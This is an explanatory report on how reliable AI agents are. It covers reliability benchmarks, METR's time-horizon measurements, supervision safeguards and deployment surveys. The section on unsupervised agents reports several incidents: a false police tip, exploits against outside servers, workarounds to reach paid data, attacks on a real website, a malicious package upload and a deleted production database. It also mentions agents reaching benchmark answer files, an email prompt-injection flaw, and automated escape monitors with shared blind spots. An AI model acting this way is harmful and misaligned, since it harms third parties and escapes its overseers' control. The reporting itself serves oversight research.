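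Every agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where possible. The remaining variation came mostly from tiny rounding differences and changing loads on the providers' servers. Developers often use a higher temperature to get better results, so agents in normal use may be less consistent than these.

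Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, also describes several problems with the tests that the researchers fixed for the final version of the study. Agents could reach a file containing the GAIA answers, and some went straight to websites that hosted the answers. Another fault made agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet.

They also corrected the formula for outcome consistency. The original formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded four times out of five scored the same as one that succeeded twice. Their February 2026 summary, which is still easy to find, reports a range of 30% to 75% based on the original formula, which is too low. Under the corrected formula, the 15 models score between 0.55 and 0.87.

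### What they found

Averaged over the two benchmarks, success rates range from 17% to 80% across the 15 models, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The tracker gives the detailed results behind such figures on the pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Anthropic released Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, in March 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

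| Airline tasks | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Runs without a violation | 36% | 95% | 94% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

The success rate almost quadrupled from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, but outcome consistency barely changed. Claude 3 Haiku scored well on consistency because it mostly failed, and failed on the same tasks each time. GPT-5.5's score of 0.83 means it had mixed results on roughly five to seven of the 26 tasks. An airline that tested each task only once would have learned little about how reliably GPT-5.5 handles those tasks.

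Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a problem, which adds variation between runs. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA.

Whether the overall gains in reliability are "small" depends partly on the scale. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, the failure rate on the airline tasks fell by about half, from 39.7% to 20.5%. The shortfall from perfect reliability fell by nearly as much, about two-fifths, from 0.19 to 0.11. Robustness, one of the three parts of the overall score, also has little room to improve, because every model already scores at least 0.84 on it.

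The results on GAIA support the view much more strongly. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on GAIA, compared with 0.84 on the airline tasks. The researchers think the difference may be due to the airline tasks being more structured. An airline agent has a limited set of tools and gets replies from the customer, while an agent searching the open web can go wrong in many more ways. Most work that people want to delegate for hours at a time is probably closer to GAIA in this respect.

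Rewording the tasks produced a similar pattern. Most of the leading models coped with it on the airline tasks, where a misread request still leads to one of a few possible actions. Several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA, because a slightly different reading of the question can start a completely different search.

Technical faults caused little trouble, but this is limited evidence that agents can handle them, because the test software seems to have resolved most faults first. Each tool call had a 20% chance of a simulated fault. According to the study's published pseudocode, the software then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries would fail about one time in ten, so the agent would have to deal with an error in only about 2% of calls. Rabanser and colleagues also say that their disturbances cover a small part of what agents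 meet in practice.

Calibration improved the most, particularly in Claude models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Newer models have therefore become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not always at recognising which attempts failed. Even GPT-5.5's predictability score of 0.84 on the airline tasks is modest, because an agent with the same success rate would get the same score by reporting 80% confidence every time.

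The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation in the airline tests, and serious violations were rare. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about eight of its 130 runs, with an average severity weight of 0.6, slightly worse than "medium". Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate. GPT-4o identified and graded the violations, although it is older and weaker than most of the agents it judged, and the researchers list the lack of human checks as a limitation.

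The study's narrow range of tasks and scaffolds matters more for the general claim. It covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and neither scaffold is a leading commercial product such as Claude Code. A scaffold that checked results or kept a fixed plan might make the same model more consistent. The researchers plan to test commercial scaffolds next.

The study includes no model released after May 2026, so it can't settle how reliable the best agents are now. *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting*, by Toloka, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, gives some evidence about a later model. It compares two versions of GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5. Both GPT-5.6 versions did better on most public agent tests but 4 to 9 percentage points worse on Toloka's own business workflows. Toloka examined the 153 workflows whose results had changed most and found that two-thirds of the new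 failures involved a wrong value or an unnecessary action. Often the agent did the right thing and then continued, for instance by opening a duplicate ticket. These are the kinds of failure that worry Narayanan and Kapoor, though the test comes from one vendor and covers one family of models.

### Why deployment lags behind capability

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their wider argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI will change the economy over decades, and they apply the word even to technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect the change to take that long because researchers have to invent better methods, companies have to turn the methods into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work, each at its own pace. Rapid progress in methods doesn't remove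 the limits on product development or adoption.

They begin explaining the reliability gap by comparing chess with driving. AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and within hours played better than any person. Losing a game did no harm, so it could make millions of mistakes. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions, where they collect better data. That loop took more than two decades because at each stage developers could extend it only as far as was safe.

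Agents that book travel or answer customers fall between the two. Their mistakes do much less harm than a car crash, but still too much for companies to let them learn by making thousands of mistakes with real customers. Agents need experience of real work to become reliable, but companies won't give them that experience until they are reliable.

The self-driving company Waymo avoided this problem by starting small. Skorburg (2026) recounts in *Will AI Harm Us?* that Waymo first ran cars with safety drivers in a sunny suburb of Phoenix with new roads laid out in a grid. By June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Skorburg contrasts this with language-model agents, which companies release with broad abilities and much less reliability. The example supports the claim that dependable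 autonomy takes years, but also shows that developers can achieve it, at least for one well-defined job.

Where errors are dangerous, a good test result can also be misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Experiences like this make hospitals, courts and regulators cautious about complex models. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 applications that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, and most relied on statistical methods that are decades old.

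Other delays have little to do with errors. Factories saved little from electric power until their owners rebuilt them around production lines, almost 40 years after the first central power station. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so a developer can't simply give it to an agent. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Narayanan, quoted by O'Reilly, later said that about a year after the first reasoning models appeared, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users were using them on a given day.

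Even a perfectly reliable agent would face these delays, so low adoption is poor evidence of unreliability. Tian's *A Data-Driven Explanation* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that the share of organisations deploying agents is still below 10% in almost every business function. Witkin's *AI's Reliability Gap* (2026) cites a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which coding agents raised programming activity by 180% but product releases by only 30%. One would expect both findings if agents were unreliable, but also if companies were slow to reorganise or if writing code had never been the main thing holding up releases.

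*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to the essay, agrees that agents' reliability trails their capability and that safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact. Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position. In *At a glance*, they list an essay from June 2026 on why AI won't replace software engineers and one from August on why agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

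Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent must be depends on whether anyone checks its work. For high-stakes work without supervision, they think success rates of 99.9% to 99.999% are necessary before unpredictable failures stop mattering. If an airline handles 10,000 refunds a day, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time gets 100 wrong each day. At 99.9% it gets 10 wrong a day, and at 99.999% it gets one wrong every ten days. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach such rates, though others expect further gains in capability to solve the problem.

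On METR's curve, with a slope of 0.6, an agent that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would reach 99.9% success only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, and a company can design a narrow job to be much easier than METR's tasks of the same length. But the estimate shows how someone can accept the whole of METR's trend and still refuse to let an agent handle refunds unsupervised.

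The same agent may be adequate as an assistant. When a programmer reads a suggestion before using it, an inconsistent agent wastes some time but does little harm. Rabanser and colleagues believe this is how coding assistants spread widely while they were still unreliable.

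## The view that agents are ready for supervised work

Many companies use agents that they expect to make mistakes. In their view, readiness depends as much on how an agent is restricted and supervised as on the agent itself. An agent that should not work unsupervised can still be useful if it takes a limited number of steps, has narrow permissions and passes its results to a person for review.

The argument follows from the formula for expected loss per task, (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. The success rate p depends largely on the model, but a company can raise the catch rate d by checking more work, and lower the loss L by limiting what the agent can do, without waiting for a better model. Suppose the airline's agent handles 99% of its 10,000 daily refund requests correctly. If 7,000 requests are for $50, 3,000 are for $600, and every mistake costs the full refund, the agent working alone would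 lose the airline $21,500 a day. If staff review only the $600 refunds and catch 95% of the mistakes in them, the loss falls to $4,400, and 70% of requests still go through without review.

Developers describe their own systems in similar terms. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents that employees and customers were already using. When asked for their top priority, 38% of the developers chose technical performance, which includes reliability, and 17% chose compliance. The researchers call it a paradox that such agents reached production, and explain it by saying that development teams restricted where the agents could act and how much they could decide.

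### Common safeguards and what they protect against

The most familiar safeguard is approval, in which the agent prepares an action and waits for a person to agree before carrying it out. Companies tend to reserve approval for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as sending money or deleting records. In one case that Pan and colleagues examined, an agent recommends repairs to live computer systems and an engineer carries them out. Approval stops only the mistakes that the approver can recognise. A developer reviewing the Berlin shop's repair would have had to think of summer time to see the mistake, because the repair had passed the tests.

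Restricting an agent's access limits the damage it can do even when nobody is watching. Another agent in the same study investigates faults and writes reports for engineers, but it can only read the live system, so a wrong conclusion can't damage anything directly. Other teams give an agent the same permissions as the employee using it. Narrow access also limits the harm when an outsider takes control of an agent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since repaired, that let a specially written email expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. An agent that reads email but can't send anything outside the company is much less useful to such an attacker. Microsoft now advises companies to give each agent only the access it needs and to design their systems assuming that attackers will get in.

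Automatic tests check every result with little effort. Three of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed let agents make changes only in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, where software checks the changes against fixed rules before they go live. Tests are good at catching faults that their author foresaw, such as a program that no longer runs or a payment above a set limit, but they don't catch unforeseen ones.

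Some companies check a random sample of finished work. This can't prevent a mistake that has already reached a customer, but it shows how often the agent fails and whether it is getting worse. If a share q of the results is wrong and a company checks n of them, its chance of finding at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − q)^n

If one result in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer who checks 50 results has about a 40% chance of finding a mistake, and one who checks 300 has a 95% chance. If one in a thousand is wrong, a reviewer who checks 300 has about a 75% chance of finding none. Sampling is therefore useful for catching frequent, moderate errors, but it is a poor way to guard against rare disasters.

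Finally, an agent can hand over a task when it is unsure. In two cases studied by Pan and colleagues, including an agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers, a second language model scores each answer. Experts check the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The benefit depends on how well the scores separate wrong answers from right ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and experts check the 200 with the lowest scores. They will find all 100 mistakes if the scores are perfect, but only about 20 if the scores are no better than chance.

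Agents also stop to consult users without a separate judge prompting them. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Stopping more often on hard tasks is a good sign, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

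### How companies run agents in practice

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, then concentrated on 86 systems that were in use or on trial with real users. Of the 60 respondents who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said no more than about ten, and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each part but can't change the order or the goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with strict tests.

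People also did much of the checking. Among 31 respondents, who could choose several methods, 74% relied on people to judge whether results were correct, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used fixed rules. About half of the agents served employees of the company that ran them, so mistakes had smaller consequences and an expert was nearby. Two-thirds of respondents accepted response times of minutes or longer, which gives someone time to check the result.

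These figures describe agents that had already reached users, and many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks. The figures show that bounded, supervised agents were common, but not that supervision made them succeed, because the study has no comparable group of failed projects. The step counts are also dated, since the interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which later models have far surpassed.

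Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, found that people supervised programming agents less closely over time. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In a sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. A language model classified the actions, and manual checks showed that it sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when they did not, so the 73% figure is probably too high.

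Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang", but this doesn't follow from turn lengths and test results alone. People who think agents are ready for supervised work would expect such a gap even if every user were perfectly informed, because it makes sense to stop an agent well before the limit of what it can sometimes do. Experienced users' shift from approving each step to watching for problems supports the case for supervised work more directly, because it suggests that they have found a way to supervise with less effort. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may also interrupt more because they bring harder tasks.

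Outside programming, companies were much more cautious, at least in 2025. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, 6% fully trusted agents to run core business processes on their own, and 43% trusted them only with limited or routine tasks (Fortune, 2025). Amazon's cloud business and Workato, an automation company, sponsored the survey, and both had an interest in showing greater trust in agents.

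### Whether companies are returning to human review

Plumb reports a fall in the share of organisations that allow changes without human review or plan to. The data come from monthly surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site, which seem to show companies becoming more cautious during 2026. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), which covers the June survey, gives a longer comparison, and a news briefing by Renascence gives the size of the July sample.

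| Survey in 2026 | Organisations or respondents | Allow or plan changes without human review |
|---|---|---|
| June | 157 | about two-thirds |
| July | 108 | 75% |
| August | 140 | 56% |

July was a peak, so the decline to August looks steeper from July than from June. A fall of 19 points would be too large to be chance if the samples were random, but VentureBeat surveyed a separate group of volunteers each time, drawn from its readers and panel members. In August, 53% of them had the final say on buying AI, compared with 44% in July. Plumb points out that the share also fell among those with the final say, from 88% to 61%, and takes this as a sign of a real change. But the groups probably differed in other ways too. Use of OpenAI's testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, and it is more likely that different companies answered than that so many adopted a new tool in four weeks.

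In August, most organisations with autonomous agents had not yet removed human review, even for low-risk changes. Of these organisations, 32% already let some low-risk changes through without it, 24% were working towards doing so, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future. The headline figure of 56% combines the first two groups.

They had reason to be careful. Of the August respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% said at least one agent or AI feature had passed those tests within the past year and then failed in front of customers. About half reported such a failure in each of the two earlier surveys. The answers show that passing a company's own tests is weak evidence that a change is safe, though human reviewers might not have caught these failures either.

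### What agents have done without supervision

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The agent was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages as part of an automated exercise. One page had a form for tips, and the agent wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. The police system marked the message as spam, and no detective received it. Anthropic discovered the incident 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

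The agent's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit filling in forms. A written list of prohibitions covers only what its author thought of, and relies on the model to interpret it as intended. Software that blocked all submissions to outside websites would have stopped the tip however the agent interpreted its instructions. So would a rule that a person must approve every message to someone outside the company.

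The tip was one of several unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude models had also exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data that the owners charged for. Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

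More serious incidents came from cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic asked models to attack practice targets. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The false information explains only part of this behaviour, because when Anthropic later altered the record of one run to add stronger signs that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything, and adds that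 the models never hid what they had done.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's live database and all its backups in nine seconds. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) lists this as one of 19 unsanctioned actions recorded that year by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. These incidents show what kinds of harm are possible and which safeguards would have been fast enough to prevent them. They can't show how often agents cause harm, because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, and companies differ in how much they disclose.

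Microsoft holds that people must always be able to stop an agent. *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive wants companies to treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control. He also wants an authorised person to be able to halt it mid-task. A month earlier, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal) described draft rules for Microsoft's own models that put human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. The draft requires a model to accept being shut down, and to leave a task unfinished if the only way to finish it is to work around a restriction. Microsoft had not yet used the draft to train models.

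The ability to stop an agent is most useful in long runs, where a person has time to notice a problem. Someone who was watching could have limited the attacks on the company website, which continued over several runs. Supervision of this kind would have done little about the deleted database or the false tip, because nobody can read, understand and cancel an action within nine seconds, let alone one that takes a single click. Preventing fast, irreversible actions requires limits set before the agent starts.

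### Whether people can supervise many fast agents

Critics of supervised work doubt that the supervision is real. If a reviewer receives 200 requests for approval in a day and only one is wrong, the reviewer learns from the other 199 that clicking "yes" is safe. Qi and colleagues note that an agent's explanations help people audit its work, but increase misplaced trust if they don't reflect what the agent really did. Many companies also can't tell whether their reviews are any good. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 62% of IT professionals use agents to diagnose outages, while 56% can't measure the quality of the agents' output.

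Agents can also produce work faster than even a perfectly attentive reviewer can check it. Suppose an agent takes 20 minutes to produce work that takes a person ten minutes to review. One reviewer can keep up with two such agents. If a new model does the same work in five minutes, one reviewer can't keep up with even a single agent. Companies already complain about this. Agile Brand Guide's *Roughly 80% of Marketing, Engineering, and IT Leaders Say Manual Validation Is Blocking AI* (2026) reports a survey by Pantheon, a website-hosting company that benefits if customers publish faster. A later study by Anthropic found that programmers who use Claude Code now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, so approving each action would take up much of their working time.

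Supporters reply that supervision doesn't require a person to check everything. The airline's staff read only the large refunds, and an agent with read-only access needs no approval to read. Anthropic argues that laws requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would gain from lighter rules, but its argument is consistent with the critics' point about reviewers who click "yes" without reading.

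Software can also do much of the supervision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that looks for attempts to break out of the test environment during the company's internal tests. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It is fast enough to prevent a nine-second disaster, which a human supervisor with a stop button is not, provided it detects the danger. Automatic checks can also cover far more material than people can. Anthropic searched 481 million records, which would take about 4,000 people a full year at one minute per record.

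Adding checks helps most when they miss different mistakes. If a human reviewer and an automatic monitor each catch 80% of mistakes independently, together they catch 96%, because the monitor catches 80% of what the reviewer misses. If they miss the same mistakes, together they still catch only 80%. A monitor built on a language model may well share blind spots with the agent it watches, and a person who trusts the monitor may look less carefully. The company behind the false tip ran automatic monitors and still missed the incident for more than two months. The tip was an invented witness statement on a web form, which doesn't look like an escape from a test environment.

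The reply is more convincing for software than for most other work. Programmers can run code, compare it with the previous version and reverse a bad change, so they can supervise an agent without repeating what it did. Anthropic warns that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. The developers of the insurance agent got their feedback late, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. An expert has to judge that kind of work before it goes out, so one expert can supervise only a limited number of agents, even if the agents get faster.

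## Whether human time is a sound measure of difficulty for agents

Much of the case for rapid progress towards autonomy depends on METR's time horizon, which uses the time a task takes a person as a measure of its difficulty for an agent. This is reasonable only if difficulty for agents rises regularly with the time people need. Outside software, human time can be a very poor guide. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a main author of its 2025 paper, put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. He also reported that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because of models' poor vision.

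### Whether longer tasks are harder for agents

In October 2026, Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the link between human time and difficulty for agents on METR's own data, which covered 26 AI models and 228 tasks. They used item-response theory, a set of statistical methods common in standardised testing. Raw scores can't show whether a pupil who got 12 questions right on an easy paper is better than one who got 9 right on a hard paper. But if enough pupils have answered overlapping sets of questions, researchers can estimate both the pupils' ability and the questions' difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers, counting a question as hard if even able pupils miss it.

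Here the pupils are AI models and the questions are tasks. If p is the chance that model j completes task i, then

logit p = α_j − β·θ_i

where α_j is the model's ability, θ_i is the task's difficulty and β is how steeply success falls as difficulty rises. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so that every doubling of the time adds the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that can bend but can't slope downwards.

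The curve was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For the models, a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult than a 3-minute one. So equal multiples on METR's chart, such as a rise from 3 to 30 minutes and one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, can be very unequal improvements. The flexible curve was also better than the straight line at predicting results on tasks left out of the calculation, on all 12 scores the statisticians used.

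The flat stretch may be partly due to how people spend their time on short tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's finding that people attempting tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An agent reads the instructions in seconds, so this time adds nothing to the difficulty for the agent.

The correction substantially changes the horizons of models from GPT-4's generation, which were between 2 and 15 minutes, and moves some of them outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the straight line and the flexible curve give nearly the same result. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and they found that their ability scores, once rescaled, match METR's horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's chart is therefore a good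 record of how the models' ability on these tasks has changed, even where its horizon lengths are wrong.

The time a task takes humans leaves much of its difficulty for agents unexplained. If METR's curve gave each agent's true chance of success and every run were independent, all of an agent's runs at a task would have the same result in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%, because some tasks of a given length are easy for an agent and others are too hard for it.

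On other sets of tasks, human time may barely predict whether agents succeed. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of programming jobs with known prices, which should roughly reflect the hours each job takes. Yet price had no correlation with a model's success rate. "I still don't know why this is," Kwa writes. METR also found only a weak link between human time and success on questions about videos.

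The same could happen with longer software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian had no tasks above about 30 hours, and they see no reason for the line to stay nearly straight beyond that. If difficulty levels off after a week of human work, horizons will rise sharply with little real improvement. If difficulty rises more steeply, horizons will seem to stall. The longer tasks in METR's November 2026 update make this a practical concern.

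### How accurate the human times are

About four people typically attempted each task. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry estimated the size of the errors in human task times. About 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates fall within a factor of four. If an expert puts a task at eight hours, its true length could easily be anywhere from 2 to 32 hours. On Barry's figures, the average of two successful attempts is usually within a factor of two.

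Witkin thinks the errors are worse than random noise. METR recruited most of its human testers through its employees' professional networks and often gave them tasks outside their speciality. It also paid them by the hour, which he calls bizarre in a study of how long people take. METR offered bonuses for success and for being the fastest, but he argues that the average tester still earned more by working slowly.

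The incentive to work slowly was weaker than that suggests. A tester paid $80 an hour, on a task that takes people four hours on average, would earn $80 by taking an extra hour. But the bonus for the fastest time is the hourly rate multiplied by the average time, or $320, so the extra hour raises expected earnings only if it lowers the chance of winning the bonus by less than 25 percentage points. The tester could also spend that hour on another paid task.

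Witkin's better evidence is METR's comparison on problems from its own software, where the engineers who maintain the software were 5 to 18 times faster than outside testers. If the same gap applied to every task, a 27-hour horizon would equal about 1.5 to 5.5 hours of work by an engineer who knows the code. The true correction is probably smaller, because METR designs its test tasks to need little background knowledge, which would remove much of the maintainers' advantage. METR recommends reading a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours.

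Discarding failed attempts has the opposite effect. If someone gives up after six hours, the task probably takes that person more than six hours, but METR's average ignores the attempt. In a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in late November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. According to Kwa, METR left failures out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

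Witkin also objected that METR's confidence intervals ignore uncertainty in the human times, and predicted that intervals for those times would be "enormous". ErnestScribbler has since added this uncertainty to the calculation, and the intervals for the models' horizons widened by only 14%. Random errors largely cancel out, because some tasks' times are too long and others are too short, but an error shared by all the tasks would remain. If METR's testers were all slower or faster than typical professionals by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 27 hours could then really be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62.

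### Why the best models are the hardest to measure

METR estimates an agent's time horizon using some tasks short enough for it to complete and others long enough that it fails. When an agent starts to complete the longest tasks, too few failures remain to locate its limit. The interval around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was therefore wide, from 5 to 66 hours, and its upper end was more than twice as long as any task the model had attempted.

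A single task can then change the estimate a lot. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing one could have changed it to something like 8 or 20 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Longer tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. Few experienced programmers could take a month away from their jobs to try it. Even before the test became too easy, it had few tasks in the range that separated the leading models. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, pointed out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, which was that range in 2025.

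Barry found that results on very short tasks also affect the horizon. When he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve. With no tasks above 30 hours to constrain it, the flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so removing the failures shortens the horizon.

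Barry tried several other choices that METR could reasonably have made.

| How METR calculates Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon | Result |
|---|---|
| Published method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| All tasks, adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

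To make the adjustment, he added increasing amounts of artificial error to the human times, measured how much the horizon rose, and projected the trend back to zero error. The result is very uncertain, and he can't rule out either no reduction or a 60% reduction. There is still good reason to expect some reduction, because the largest estimates in any rough set are the most likely to be too high, and the longest tasks largely determine the best models' horizons.

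All the results in the table fall within METR's original interval, the last one barely, but all are lower than the published figure. When a model nears the limit of a test, its true horizon is therefore probably shorter than the central estimate, though nobody can say by how much. The harder tasks in the November update raised the limit, but models will reach it again if they keep improving at the present rate.

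The 80% horizons are even less certain. Barry's alternative curves raise them by up to 100%. Jonas Moss, a statistical modeller, argues in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026) that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, but a commenter on his post used a similar approach and got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. Kwa says part of the difficulty is that METR describes each model with only two numbers, the position and slope of its curve, so the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement. A model that gets better at tasks it usually fails can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, because its curve becomes flatter.

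This weakens the argument that dependable agents are only a few doublings behind capable ones. If Moss is right, the 80% horizons are a further 3.3 doublings behind, which is a year at the current pace. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, but METR has only 228 in total.

### How far the growth rate can be trusted

An error that scales every task's human time by the same factor does not change the doubling time. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. This is why doubling times barely moved in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

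Witkin replies that the errors probably aren't equal. A specialist can't do a one-minute task much faster than anyone else, but might finish in two hours a task that takes a generalist ten. If METR's times are exaggerated mainly for long tasks, horizons have grown more slowly than its chart shows. Kwa answers that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with length wouldn't change the doubling time much.

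Kwa is right about the long-run trend, but Witkin's objection is stronger against the recent acceleration. If METR exaggerated the longer times by a factor of three compared with the shorter ones, the true increase between 2019 and early 2025 would be 500-fold instead of 1,500-fold, and the doubling time would be eight months instead of about seven. The same error would reduce the 27-fold increase since March 2025 to ninefold and lengthen the doubling time from 4.2 months to 6.3, which would eliminate most of the acceleration.

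METR's staff have raised this possibility themselves. Kwa relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. METR could instead be underestimating growth. ErnestScribbler suspects that stronger testers may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make METR's human times for long tasks too short relative to those for short tasks. Only METR has the data to check this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

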